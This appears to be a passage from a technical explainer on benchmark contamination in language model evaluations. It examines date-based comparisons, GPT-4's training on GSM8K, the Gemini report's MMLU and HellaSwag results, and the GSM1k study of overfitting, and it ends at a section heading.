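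Comparing models on the same datasets rules out dataset difficulty as an explanation, but the models with later cutoffs were generally better, which could also explain the difference. Most of the difference also appears only when the prompt includes examples. On one of the NewsMTSC sets, Alpaca scored 5.1% zero-shot and 59.2% few-shot. If Alpaca had already learned this task in training, it should have needed less help from the prompt.

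The researchers argued that instruction tuning couldn't explain the high scores of OpenAI's later models. Better instruction-following should help with old and new datasets alike, but from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. The detailed results support this only for zero-shot prompts, where the average on the seven newer datasets fell from 46.0% to 40.8%. With few-shot prompts, it rose from 47.9% to 53.4%. The fall may therefore reflect how text-davinci-002 handled instructions without examples more than which tasks it had trained on.

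### Three searches for the examples themselves

Because dates alone can't establish the cause, Li and Flanigan added three checks. They expected these checks to miss much of the contamination but produce few false positives, whereas they expected the comparison by dates to catch most of it but produce more false positives.

The first method was to inspect training data. Alpaca and Vicuna had small public fine-tuning sets, so the researchers searched them for phrases such as "classify the sentiment" and read the matches. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of sentiment classification, and its accuracy on SST-2 was 14.6 points higher than LLaMA's, averaged over zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of the entailment task in RTE, where it gained 10.6 points. The matches are direct evidence that the models had seen such tasks, but they don't establish how much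 the examples helped, because Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a dataset where the search found nothing, and Vicuna lost 23.2 on another. A search by phrase also misses examples with different wording, and this one didn't cover the web text LLaMA was originally trained on.

For the second check, the researchers asked each model to write training examples for each task. Text-davinci-001 did so for 3 of the 16 datasets, text-davinci-002 for 7, and both text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 13. Zero-shot performance on the older datasets rose over roughly the same sequence of models. The examples didn't have to match real ones, because the researchers counted any example of the task as contamination. But a capable model might invent a film review and label it "positive" without having seen the dataset. Failures by base models are also uninformative, because those models couldn't follow the request.

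Two of the 13 datasets, FOMC and NewsMet, came out after these models' cutoffs. FOMC, the Federal Reserve dataset, could plausibly have leaked, because its creators tested it on OpenAI's models before publication and OpenAI may have trained on what they submitted. If it did, the dataset is contaminated even though its release date classifies it as clean. Otherwise, the models produced examples of a task they had never seen, which makes the check less reliable than it appears. Excluding every pair for which a model could produce examples left 51 pairs from after the cutoff, and only one of them had a score significantly above the baseline.

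The third check was a membership inference attack, a test of whether particular items were in a model's training data. It used Spider, a benchmark in which the model turns a question into a database query. The researchers withheld the names of the database's tables and columns, then counted how often a model's query exactly matched the official answer. A match on a long query with unusual names would be hard to explain without memorisation. Short queries are easier to guess. To take an invented example, many models would answer "How many students are there?" with `SELECT count(*) FROM student`.

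Later models produced more exact matches, and the number of matches had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy when the prompt did include the names. Models that are better at programming would both guess more queries exactly and write more correct ones, so a strong correlation is likely even without contamination. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't determine how much of the improvement came from contamination. The attack also doesn't work for classification, where a model may have seen a sentence without its label.

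Together, the checks are good evidence that some of these models had seen examples of some of these tasks, but they don't show that this exposure caused most of the 37-point gap.

### Comparisons by date on later models

Similar drops have since appeared outside classification. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports Horace He's observation that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent easy ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 Turbo solved any problem published after the cutoff on Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming puzzles. That study also warned that unobserved factors might affect both problem difficulty and the models' success over time.

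*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compared results by programming language as well as by date. GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java problems from before its cutoff and 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its success rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. The rate stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, for which there is much less training data. If the later problems had simply been harder, one might expect a drop in all four languages, though low scores can't fall as far.

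Performance doesn't always drop on questions about material from after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) used questions generated by a language model from source material with known dates, and found no systematic decline after the cutoff over a 26-month period. It concluded that the decline depends on how a benchmark turns its source material into questions. The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that a model hadn't seen the underlying material.

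The comparison has also become harder because nearly every current model has a training cutoff later than the release of the best-known benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) could not run it for seven of ten benchmarks because there was no group of models from before their release. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) met the same problem. It found a stable effect only with a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, where the models on either side overlapped in ability, unlike those in the 2024 study.

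A more careful version tests the same questions on a series of models trained on text up to different years. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter series and found that correct answers did not become more probable once a benchmark was public, compared with benchmarks released at other times. This design avoids most of the objections about difficulty and ability, but the result covers only one series of small models, whose training text had little word-for-word overlap with the benchmarks.

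### GPT-4 and the GSM8K training set

Developers sometimes disclose that a model trained on a benchmark's task. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 92.0% on GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt, in a column for few-shot results. In a footnote and an appendix, OpenAI explains that it included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pre-training data, along with training problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. OpenAI advises readers to treat the score as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning".

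This is task contamination with little sign of test-set contamination. From a sample of 1,000 questions, OpenAI estimated that about 1% of the test set overlapped with the training data. The 92.0% is still a few-shot score under the definition Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, because the prompt contained five exemplars, but not under Li and Flanigan's definition, because the model had already been trained on many more.

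The disclosure also shows a weakness in comparisons by date. OpenAI created GSM8K and published it in October 2021, a month after the cutoff usually given for GPT-4, so a comparison based on those dates would have classed GSM8K as a dataset the model couldn't have seen.

We don't know how much the training problems raised GPT-4's score. GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% with five exemplars in the same table, but GPT-4 was stronger in many other ways, so the difference between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of those problems. The report has neither a zero-shot GSM8K score nor a result for a version of GPT-4 trained without the problems. The gains in Zhou and colleagues' simulation are a poor guide, because their models trained on concentrated benchmark data, while such data was a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training data.

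Another approach, called "train-before-test", gives every model the same training before the test instead of looking for models without exposure to the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes the method's main difficulty, which is that results on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which training data the evaluator chooses. The paper proposes a version based on reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

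### Measuring the effect of exposure directly

An experimenter who controls exposure to the answers can separate its effect from those of difficulty and ability, which dates can't do. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 new programming tasks that a model could answer reliably only if it had seen the answer in training. In an invented example, the task with the key "K-417" is to find all records with a value of at least some threshold, and the possible thresholds are 3, 5, 7 and 9. A private list assigns 7 to that key. Nothing in the task indicates this, so a model that hasn't seen the list has a 25% chance of being right.

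Singh tested Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 4 31B on tasks in Python and in SQL, a language for querying databases. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. One adapter trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Each answer appeared 64 times, in two formats. Only one of the two adapters had trained on the answer to any given task, so comparing them on the same task removes differences in difficulty. Each adapter answered every task 16 times.

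| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Effect of exposure | Effect after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 points | +3.28 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 points | +2.80 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 points | +5.60 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 points | +4.51 points |

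All of these effects were statistically significant. The last column covers versions of the tasks with renamed tables, columns or data fields. Simple paraphrasing barely changed the effects, which ranged from 3.21 to 10.31 points. This suggests that rewording a leaked benchmark may not remove the advantage, but the rewritten tasks kept the same keys, which ordinary word problems don't have, so a model could still look up the answer it had memorised.

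The size of the effects depends on choices in the experiment. During testing, Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and a stronger setting might have produced larger gains. Singh also trained each adapter only once, so the statistical intervals don't include variation between training runs. Singh cautions that the results don't estimate the average effect of benchmark data scattered through web text.

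The experiment supports one premise of the older argument, that exposure to benchmark data can raise scores even when the test wording changes, but it doesn't test Li and Flanigan's main claim. Both adapters trained on hundreds of tasks of the same type, so comparing them cancels out any benefit from knowing the type of task and leaves the effect of having seen a particular answer, which is closer to test-set contamination. Repeating the design with examples of a task given to one adapter and withheld from the other would measure task contamination. All of Singh's prompts were zero-shot, so running this version with and without exemplars would also show whether exemplars make up for the missing training. A third option is to keep the model unchanged and write new problems to match an old benchmark, as GSM1k does for GSM8K.

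## The Gemini report: MMLU and HellaSwag at different shot counts

A developer can run a simpler version of Singh's exposure experiment by training its own model on some benchmark-related text and testing it again. Google did this with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and described the result in one paragraph of *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models. The report's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, drew more attention. Gemini Ultra, the largest model, beat or lost to OpenAI's GPT-4 depending on the method used to choose answers.

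| MMLU method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Answer chosen using 32 chains of thought | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Google took the 86.4% from OpenAI's published results and got the 87.29% from its own run of GPT-4 in November 2023. The MMLU paper had estimated human expert performance at 89.8%. With the second method, Ultra became the first model to exceed that estimate, by about 34 of the 14,042 questions.

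### Choosing one answer from 32 attempts

Google labelled the second method "CoT@32", where CoT stands for chain of thought. The 32 is the number of attempts at each test question, not the number of exemplars in the prompt, which the results table doesn't give.

The evaluator runs the same prompt 32 times. The model picks each word partly at random, so the runs produce different chains of thought and sometimes different answers. A program counts the answers and submits the most common one if its share is large enough. Otherwise, the program submits the greedy answer, the option with the highest probability when the model answers without reasoning.

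Suppose the threshold is 60%. On a chemistry question, 26 of the 32 chains (81%) end in B, so the program submits B. On a law question, 12 chains end in C, 11 in A and 9 in D. C has only 38%, so the program submits the greedy answer, which might be A.

Google called this "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought" and tuned the threshold for each model, including GPT-4, on MMLU's validation questions. Tuning a single number on questions outside the test set leaves little room for overfitting.

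Majority voting without the threshold was already an established method. Google used it for Ultra's 94.4% on GSM8K, which the results table lists beside GPT-4's 92.0% with five worked examples. For MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Google published both Ultra's 59.4% with a single answer and its 62.4% with a majority vote over 32 answers. Voting raised the score by 5.9 points in technology and engineering but did not change it in the humanities and social sciences.

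Voting helps when a model's errors are spread across different wrong answers. If a model answers correctly in 60% of attempts and divides the rest evenly among three wrong options, the most common answer in 32 attempts will almost always be right. But if it answers correctly in 40% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 50%, the vote will usually be wrong.

### Why the ranking reversed

An appendix to *Gemini* separates the effect of voting from the effect of the threshold.

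| MMLU method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer only | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 chains only | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Majority or greedy answer, depending on agreement | 90.0% | 87.3% |

With plain voting, GPT-4 would have stayed ahead of Ultra by about 2 points. Ultra took the lead only when the program could discard the chains of thought and use the greedy answer instead.

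The full method uses the vote where the chains agreed and the greedy answer where they disagreed. Ultra scored 6 points higher with this method than with greedy answers alone, so voting added 6 points on the questions where the chains agreed. It scored 5 points higher than with plain voting, so voting lost 5 points to the greedy answer where the chains disagreed. Voting on every question therefore raised Ultra's score by 1 point. For GPT-4, voting gained about 3 points where the chains agreed and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

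Google's explanation was that chains of thought can make answers worse when a model is clearly inconsistent. This fits an independent test of Gemini Pro, the next model down, in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), where Pro scored 65.2% on MMLU with five examples and 62.1% when it reasoned first. Failed answer extraction could have had a similar effect. If many of Ultra's chains ended without an answer that the program could read, agreement would have been low, and using the greedy answer instead would have raised the score. The appendix has no figures on extraction failures, so it can't rule this out.

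GPT-4's lead with five exemplars is also uncertain. By OpenAI's figure, GPT-4 was 2.7 points ahead of Ultra, but in Google's comparison of greedy answers the gap was 0.2 points, which is too small to be meaningful on a test of this size. Google measured GPT-4 at 84.2%, about 2 points below OpenAI's figure. A different version of GPT-4, a different prompt or a different way of reading the answers could each explain the discrepancy.

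### Criticism at launch

On its launch page, Google set Ultra's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4%, with a note that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques". Critics objected that the comparison mixed two methods. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called it flawed, but also included a reply from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that the technical report compared the models like for like. Dean was right about the report, which gives all four scores. However, the launch page did not show that GPT-4 scored higher than Ultra when both were given five examples.

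*Gemini vs. GPT4*, by patrickvonplaten on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists four benchmarks on which GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both had scores with the same number of examples in the prompt. GPT-4 led by 2.7 points on MMLU and 7.5 on HellaSwag, while Ultra led by half a point or less on the other two.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, responded with a more elaborate prompting method for GPT-4. Its paper *Steering at the Frontier* reported 89.1% on MMLU from combining five calls to the model, 89.56% from twenty, and 90.10% after adding simpler prompts and a rule for choosing between the two kinds of answer. That rule used the model's confidence, much as Google's threshold used agreement. The final score beat Ultra's by about eight questions.

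In Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, Lambert dismissed both companies' comparisons as marketing because neither company could test its rival's model fairly. This objection is stronger against Microsoft's comparison than Google's. Microsoft couldn't try its method on Ultra, which Google had not yet released, but Google did run GPT-4 with its own method. Lambert also described Ultra's result as "32-shot learning", which shows how easily readers could mistake the number of attempts for the number of examples in the prompt.

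The practice continued after Gemini. Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that OpenAI announced GPT-4o with an MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with chain of thought, beside other models' scores obtained without it. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

### HellaSwag after a hundred extra steps

In each HellaSwag question, one of the four possible endings is the original text. Google fine-tuned Gemini Pro and Ultra for a hundred additional steps on website extracts that corresponded to the benchmark's training set and were not in Gemini's pre-training data. Each step updates the model's weights once, after the model processes a batch of text. Google then tested the models on HellaSwag's separate validation set.

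| Model | One exemplar | Ten exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | not reported | 87.8% |
| Gemini Ultra after extra training | 96.0% | not reported |
| Gemini Pro | not reported | 84.7% |
| Gemini Pro after extra training | 89.6% | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 92.3% | 95.3% |

Ultra scored 8.2 points higher with the extra training than it did with ten exemplars and no extra training, and Pro scored 4.9 points higher. Google concluded that HellaSwag results are "susceptible to the pretraining dataset composition" and chose to report only decontaminated results with ten exemplars. It didn't explain why it used ten, but OpenAI had used ten for GPT-4, so Google may have wanted a comparable score. Google also decided not to report results on LAMBADA, the last-word benchmark, after its search for leaked data.

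The 8.2-point increase combines the effect of the extra training with the effect of going from ten exemplars to one, so it doesn't measure either effect alone. GPT-4 scored 3 points lower with one exemplar than with ten. If the same was true of the original Ultra, it would have scored about 84.8% with one exemplar, and the extra training would have added about 11 points to that score. If the original Ultra did better with one exemplar than with ten, the training added less than 8.2 points. GPT-4's 3-point drop is only a rough guide, because Google measured one of the scores and OpenAI the other.

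The missing scores would also have shown whether exemplars hide this kind of exposure, as they did for the hypothetical Models A and B. If the extra training raised the score about as much with ten exemplars as with one, using ten would give no protection.

Still, a change in the number of exemplars is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because Ultra would have to score about 8 points higher with one exemplar than with ten. The more likely explanation is that brief training on related text can raise a HellaSwag score substantially. LLaMA-2-7B also gained on HellaSwag in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, which supports this view.

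Google didn't disclose how much text each step covered, so the "short" training may still have involved a lot of text. As in that simulation, the concentrated training may also exaggerate the effect.

It is also unclear what the models learned from the extracts. They may have learned the style of the source websites, which would make the original endings easier to recognise and would be closer to task contamination. The extracts may also have contained facts that helped with particular validation questions, which would be closer to test-set contamination even if the extracts contained no finished questions.

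The experiment offers a possible explanation for GPT-4's 7.5-point lead on HellaSwag with ten exemplars. A model could gain a lead of that size without being more capable in general if its training data happened to include more text from the relevant websites. Google couldn't check whether this was true of GPT-4 because it had no access to the model's training data.

### Both benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

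Developers still use MMLU and HellaSwag to test base models. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, includes both among its 50 benchmarks for base models, with five examples in the prompt for MMLU. Some fine-tuning research also keeps the settings of an old public leaderboard. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses five examples for MMLU and ten for HellaSwag, the same numbers as the Gemini comparison.

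The two benchmarks are less prominent in comparisons of chat and reasoning models. *OpenCompass* (2026), which describes an evaluation platform, includes neither among the six benchmarks in its main results. It does include MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. MMLU has stayed in use longer than most tests of its age. *Position* (2026), a study of state-of-the-art claims, analysed ten actively maintained benchmarks, of which only MMLU was published before 2024.

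Searches for leaked questions find more signs of exposure to MMLU than to HellaSwag. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reproduce the answer options word for word. For a DeepSeek model, the test flagged 35% of MMLU questions and 0.17% of HellaSwag questions. The MMLU figure is probably too high, because reproducing one option was enough to flag a question, and a model can guess a short option such as a number or a name. The method was also less accurate on MMLU than on HellaSwag in trials with deliberately leaked questions.

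In a stricter test, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*) gave four recent base models a normal few-shot prompt and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes continued with the next MMLU test questions in order, including their options and correct answers. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 6.9% of the MMLU test set in full, while the other three models reproduced 0.5% or less. None of the four reproduced a complete HellaSwag question.

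Google's experiment suggests that such searches could miss much of the text that raises HellaSwag scores, because text related to the training set may be enough to have this effect. Matching runs of words can't reliably catch text that is merely similar. For the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google added two filters to its word matching, one that compares texts by meaning and one that uses a model to find leaked material.

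## GSM8K and GSM1k: changing the examples on a fresh copy of a benchmark

A model that has memorised part of a benchmark should do worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to look for contamination in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The team, from Scale AI, a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and compared the scores of 63 models on the two benchmarks. They also repeated the comparison with different examples in the prompt, so their results show how much this kind of contamination test depends on the prompt.

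### Writing and matching the new problems

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*. The official solutions mark each calculation, and Zhang and colleagues counted these marks to estimate how many steps a problem takes. Annotators then saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one to match. They could not use language models or paraphrase the examples. One of their problems asks how much a street guitarist spends on strings in a year if he breaks three a week and each costs $3.

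The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, and earlier research had found that models struggle with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to bring the answers closer in size. The work cost about $180,000.

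Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. In the first, 19 people who had not written any of the problems saw sets of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking the odd one out. They picked correctly in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

In the second check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so GSM1k seemed no harder and perhaps slightly easier. But with so few people, chance could easily shift the difference by 0.4 problems, about a tenth of the average. The check also measured speed more than accuracy, and a few extra mistakes per hundred problems might not have changed the result.

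The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text predates GSM8K, so they can't have memorised it. Zhang and colleagues found minimal differences between the two benchmarks for both models. But the largest GPT-2 model solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and scores this low can't show a modest difference in difficulty.

Pythia-12B is a slightly better test. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a Pythia model as a control with low contamination, because its training text predates GSM8K's wide circulation. In the GSM1k study, Pythia-12B scored 3.6% on GSM8K and 2.5% on GSM1k with one prompt, and 4.9% and 3.0% with another. These scores are also very low, but they are slight evidence that GSM1k is a little harder for weak models, contrary to the result with people.

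### Gaps with the standard prompt

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used five examples from GSM8K's training set, drawn at random again for each test question on both benchmarks. Any given training problem had only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of appearing in any one prompt, so copying from the examples can't explain much of the result.

The largest gap between the benchmarks was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model that scored 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1k. The gaps were most consistent among Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral, where almost every version and size scored higher on GSM8K. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. So did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard that included GSM8K.

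The strongest models had almost no gap between the two benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and GPT-4 scored 1.2 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

A single model's gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores is fairly uncertain, because each benchmark has just over a thousand questions. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error of the gap is 2 points, so a gap of 3 points could be due to chance. Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores is more informative. Phi-2 scored 56.6% on GSM8K and Llama-2-70B scored 55.2%. On GSM1k, Phi-2 dropped by 6.3 points and Llama-2-70B by 0.8. If the only difference were that the new problems are harder, both models should have dropped by similar amounts.

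Even so, Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that a model that overfits a benchmark, scoring higher on it than on equivalent new questions, can still have learned to reason about such problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that frontier models may have small gaps because they can solve new problems just as well even if they have seen the old ones, or because their developers filter training data more carefully. They leaned towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. High scores also make the gap less informative, because a model that could solve 93% of GSM8K without having seen it can gain at most 7 points from memorisation.

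OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 was trained on part of GSM8K's training set, yet GPT-4 showed no gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Training on those problems would help with any grade-school word problem, including those in GSM1k, so it could raise both scores equally. Comparing the two scores can detect test-set contamination, or learned patterns that fit GSM8K unusually closely, but it can entirely miss task contamination, which Li and Flanigan's comparison by date was meant to detect.

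### Changing the exemplars

The researchers then changed the source, format and number of the exemplars, all of which included worked solutions. In GSM8K's format, a solution repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets and ends with four hash marks and the answer. In the alternative format, it ends with "The answer is" and a number.

| Prompt | Source of exemplars | Number | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
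| Standard | GSM8K training set, new draw for each question | 5 | GSM8K's own |
| Alternative | Hand-written by Wei and colleagues | 8 | "The answer is" |
| Two mixed prompts | GSM8K, one fixed set for each prompt | 8 | "The answer is" |
| Varied length | GSM8K training set, new draw for each question | 1 to 10 | GSM8K's own |

The alternative prompt uses the eight exemplars, including one about planting trees in a grove, from the original chain-of-thought experiments. All 63 models took both benchmarks with both the standard and the alternative prompt. The table shows how differently six of them responded. A positive gap means a higher score on GSM8K.

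| Model | Standard: GSM8K | Standard: GSM1k | Gap | Alternative: GSM8K | Alternative: GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 82.0% | 74.6% | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 55.2% | 51.8% | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 54.7% | 53.4% | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | 57.2% | 58.5% | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 91.3% | 92.5% | −1.2 |
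| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 76.0% | 69.6% | 6.4 |

Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with further training in mathematics, had almost the same gap with either prompt. Llama-3-8B lost most of its gap because its GSM1k score rose by 8.6 points and its GSM8K score by only 4.5. Testing Llama-3-8B with the alternative prompt alone would have given little reason to suspect contamination.

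DeepSeek-Math changed the most. Its GSM8K score quadrupled, almost certainly because the scoring program had failed to extract most of its answers to the standard prompt. Those failures had hidden a gap of 6.4 points between the two benchmarks, one of the largest in the study. If the program had missed the same share of correct answers on both, the gap would have shrunk to about 1.6 points. Instead, the model scored higher on GSM1k with the standard prompt, so it must have followed the expected format more often there.

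Zhang and colleagues concluded that roughly the same model families overfit with both prompts. Averages from their detailed results support this, though the gaps were smaller with the alternative prompt. The mean gap over all 63 models was 2.1 points with the standard prompt and 1.5 with the alternative. It fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for the six Phi models and from 2.3 to 0.9 for the ten Mistral models. With the alternative prompt, Mistral Large was no longer the only Mistral model without a gap, which weakens the argument that only its greater ability protected it.

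Results for individual models were much less stable. With the standard prompt, 17 models scored significantly higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k (two-sided test, 5% level). With the alternative prompt, 12 did. Only five models were on both lists: Math-Shepherd, Yi-6B-Chat, Cohere's Command, Phi-1.5 and Xwin-Math-13B. The second list included Pythia-12B, the model least likely to have seen GSM8K. It also included one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, while another version did slightly better on GSM1k. With so many models, a few significant results would appear by chance, so one model's result with one prompt is weak evidence about that model.

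Some comparisons between models gave similar results with both prompts. The gaps of Phi-2 and Llama-2-70B both fell with the alternative prompt, but Phi-2's gap was larger than Llama-2-70B's by 5.5 points with one prompt and 4.7 points with the other.

GSM8K exemplars could plausibly widen the gap, because a prompt full of GSM8K problems in their original layout resembles a file containing the benchmark and might lead a model to recall what came next in such a file. But the alternative prompt also differs in its format and number of exemplars, and it isn't entirely unrelated to GSM8K, because researchers have published its eight exemplars alongside GSM8K results since 2022.

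Zhang and colleagues made the two mixed prompts to separate the effect of the examples' source from that of their format. Each prompt contains eight GSM8K problems rewritten in the alternative format. They tested both on models from the families with the largest gaps. The general pattern of overfitting remained, but the size of the gaps and the order of the models depended heavily on which eight problems were in the prompt. If two sets from the same source can differ this much, testing a single set from another source can't establish that the source matters.

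Changing the number of exemplars had less effect on the conclusion. The same model families still had a gap at almost every number from one to ten, so extra exemplars didn't close it, unlike in the hypothetical example of Models A and B. GSM8K and GSM1k share a task and format, so most of what a model learns from the exemplars should raise its scores on both.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a prompt without examples, so their results can't show whether the gaps would be larger or smaller in a zero-shot evaluation.

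### When people read the answers

Like the scripts that Cheng and colleagues corrected, the scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer. It also compared answers as text, so it could mark "24.0" wrong when the official answer was "24". To measure the effect, the researchers had people read the answers of 11 models. Results for four of them follow.

| Model | GSM8K, program | GSM8K, people | GSM1k, program | GSM1k, people | Gap, program | Gap, people |
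|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 95.5% | 82.5% | 95.2% | −2.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 95.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 89.2% | 85.3% | 87.5% | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% | 37.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 |

Claude 3 Opus had been well behind GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, but a gain of 15.3 points brought the two level. In *Math*, its leaderboard for GSM1k, Scale AI attributed such jumps to "chattiness" in how the model formatted its answers. Five exemplars with the same ending had not been enough to make Opus follow the format.

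Opus's gap changed far less than its scores, because the program had missed correct answers on both benchmarks. Still, the 2.6-point change is as large as many of the gaps the researchers treated as signs of overfitting. They had also noted that Claude models did better on GSM1k, and saw this as consistent with the new problems being slightly easier, but for Opus that advantage disappeared when people read the answers.

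Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful change in overfitting among these 11 models, but they had chosen the models mainly for strong GSM1k scores. CodeLlama was the only one with a clear gap, and the group included no Phi or Yi models. The check is therefore weak evidence on whether extraction errors contributed to the largest gaps in the study.

### The likelihood of the test set

A gap shows that a model did better on the old problems, but not why. To look for memorisation more directly, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each open model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. For each problem, they added up the log-probability of every token given the text before it, then divided by the number of characters. Dividing by characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. A model that had trained on the test set should assign the text a higher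 probability, so its score should be closer to zero.

Models that assigned the test set a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the paper is inconsistent about the strength of the relationship. The abstract gives 0.36 as Spearman's r², which implies a correlation of 0.6, while the analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which implies an r² of only 0.13, a weak relationship. The paper's Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, favours the weaker reading, since its value of 0.29 usually goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.4. An older summary by Zhang and colleagues on Scale AI's website gives different figures, with an r² of 0.32 and accuracy drops of up to 13%, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

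Several models didn't fit the trend:

- Mixtral-8x22B found the test set less probable than any other model, and its instruction-tuned version found it more probable than any other. Their gaps were nearly the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
- Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but found the test set relatively improbable. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, a second model that grades each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the grades had conveyed the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems even if the problems themselves were not in the training data.
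- The Llemma mathematics models found the test set highly probable but had minimal gaps. Their training data is public, and their developers had found a very small number of GSM8K problems in it.

Zhang and colleagues concluded from these cases that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers can also overfit a benchmark indirectly, by collecting training data that resembles it or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. Conversely, a few leaked problems may have no measurable effect.

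Another weakness of the likelihood measure is that a model trained on a lot of mathematics will assign a higher likelihood to any word problem, whether or not that problem was in its training data. Comparing the same model's likelihoods for GSM8K and GSM1k would remove much of this effect. CoDeC, covered in a later section, also compares each model with itself, by measuring how exemplars change its confidence in a text. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used CoDeC and found signs of GSM8K text in the training data of four small open models.

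### Later work and the release of GSM1k

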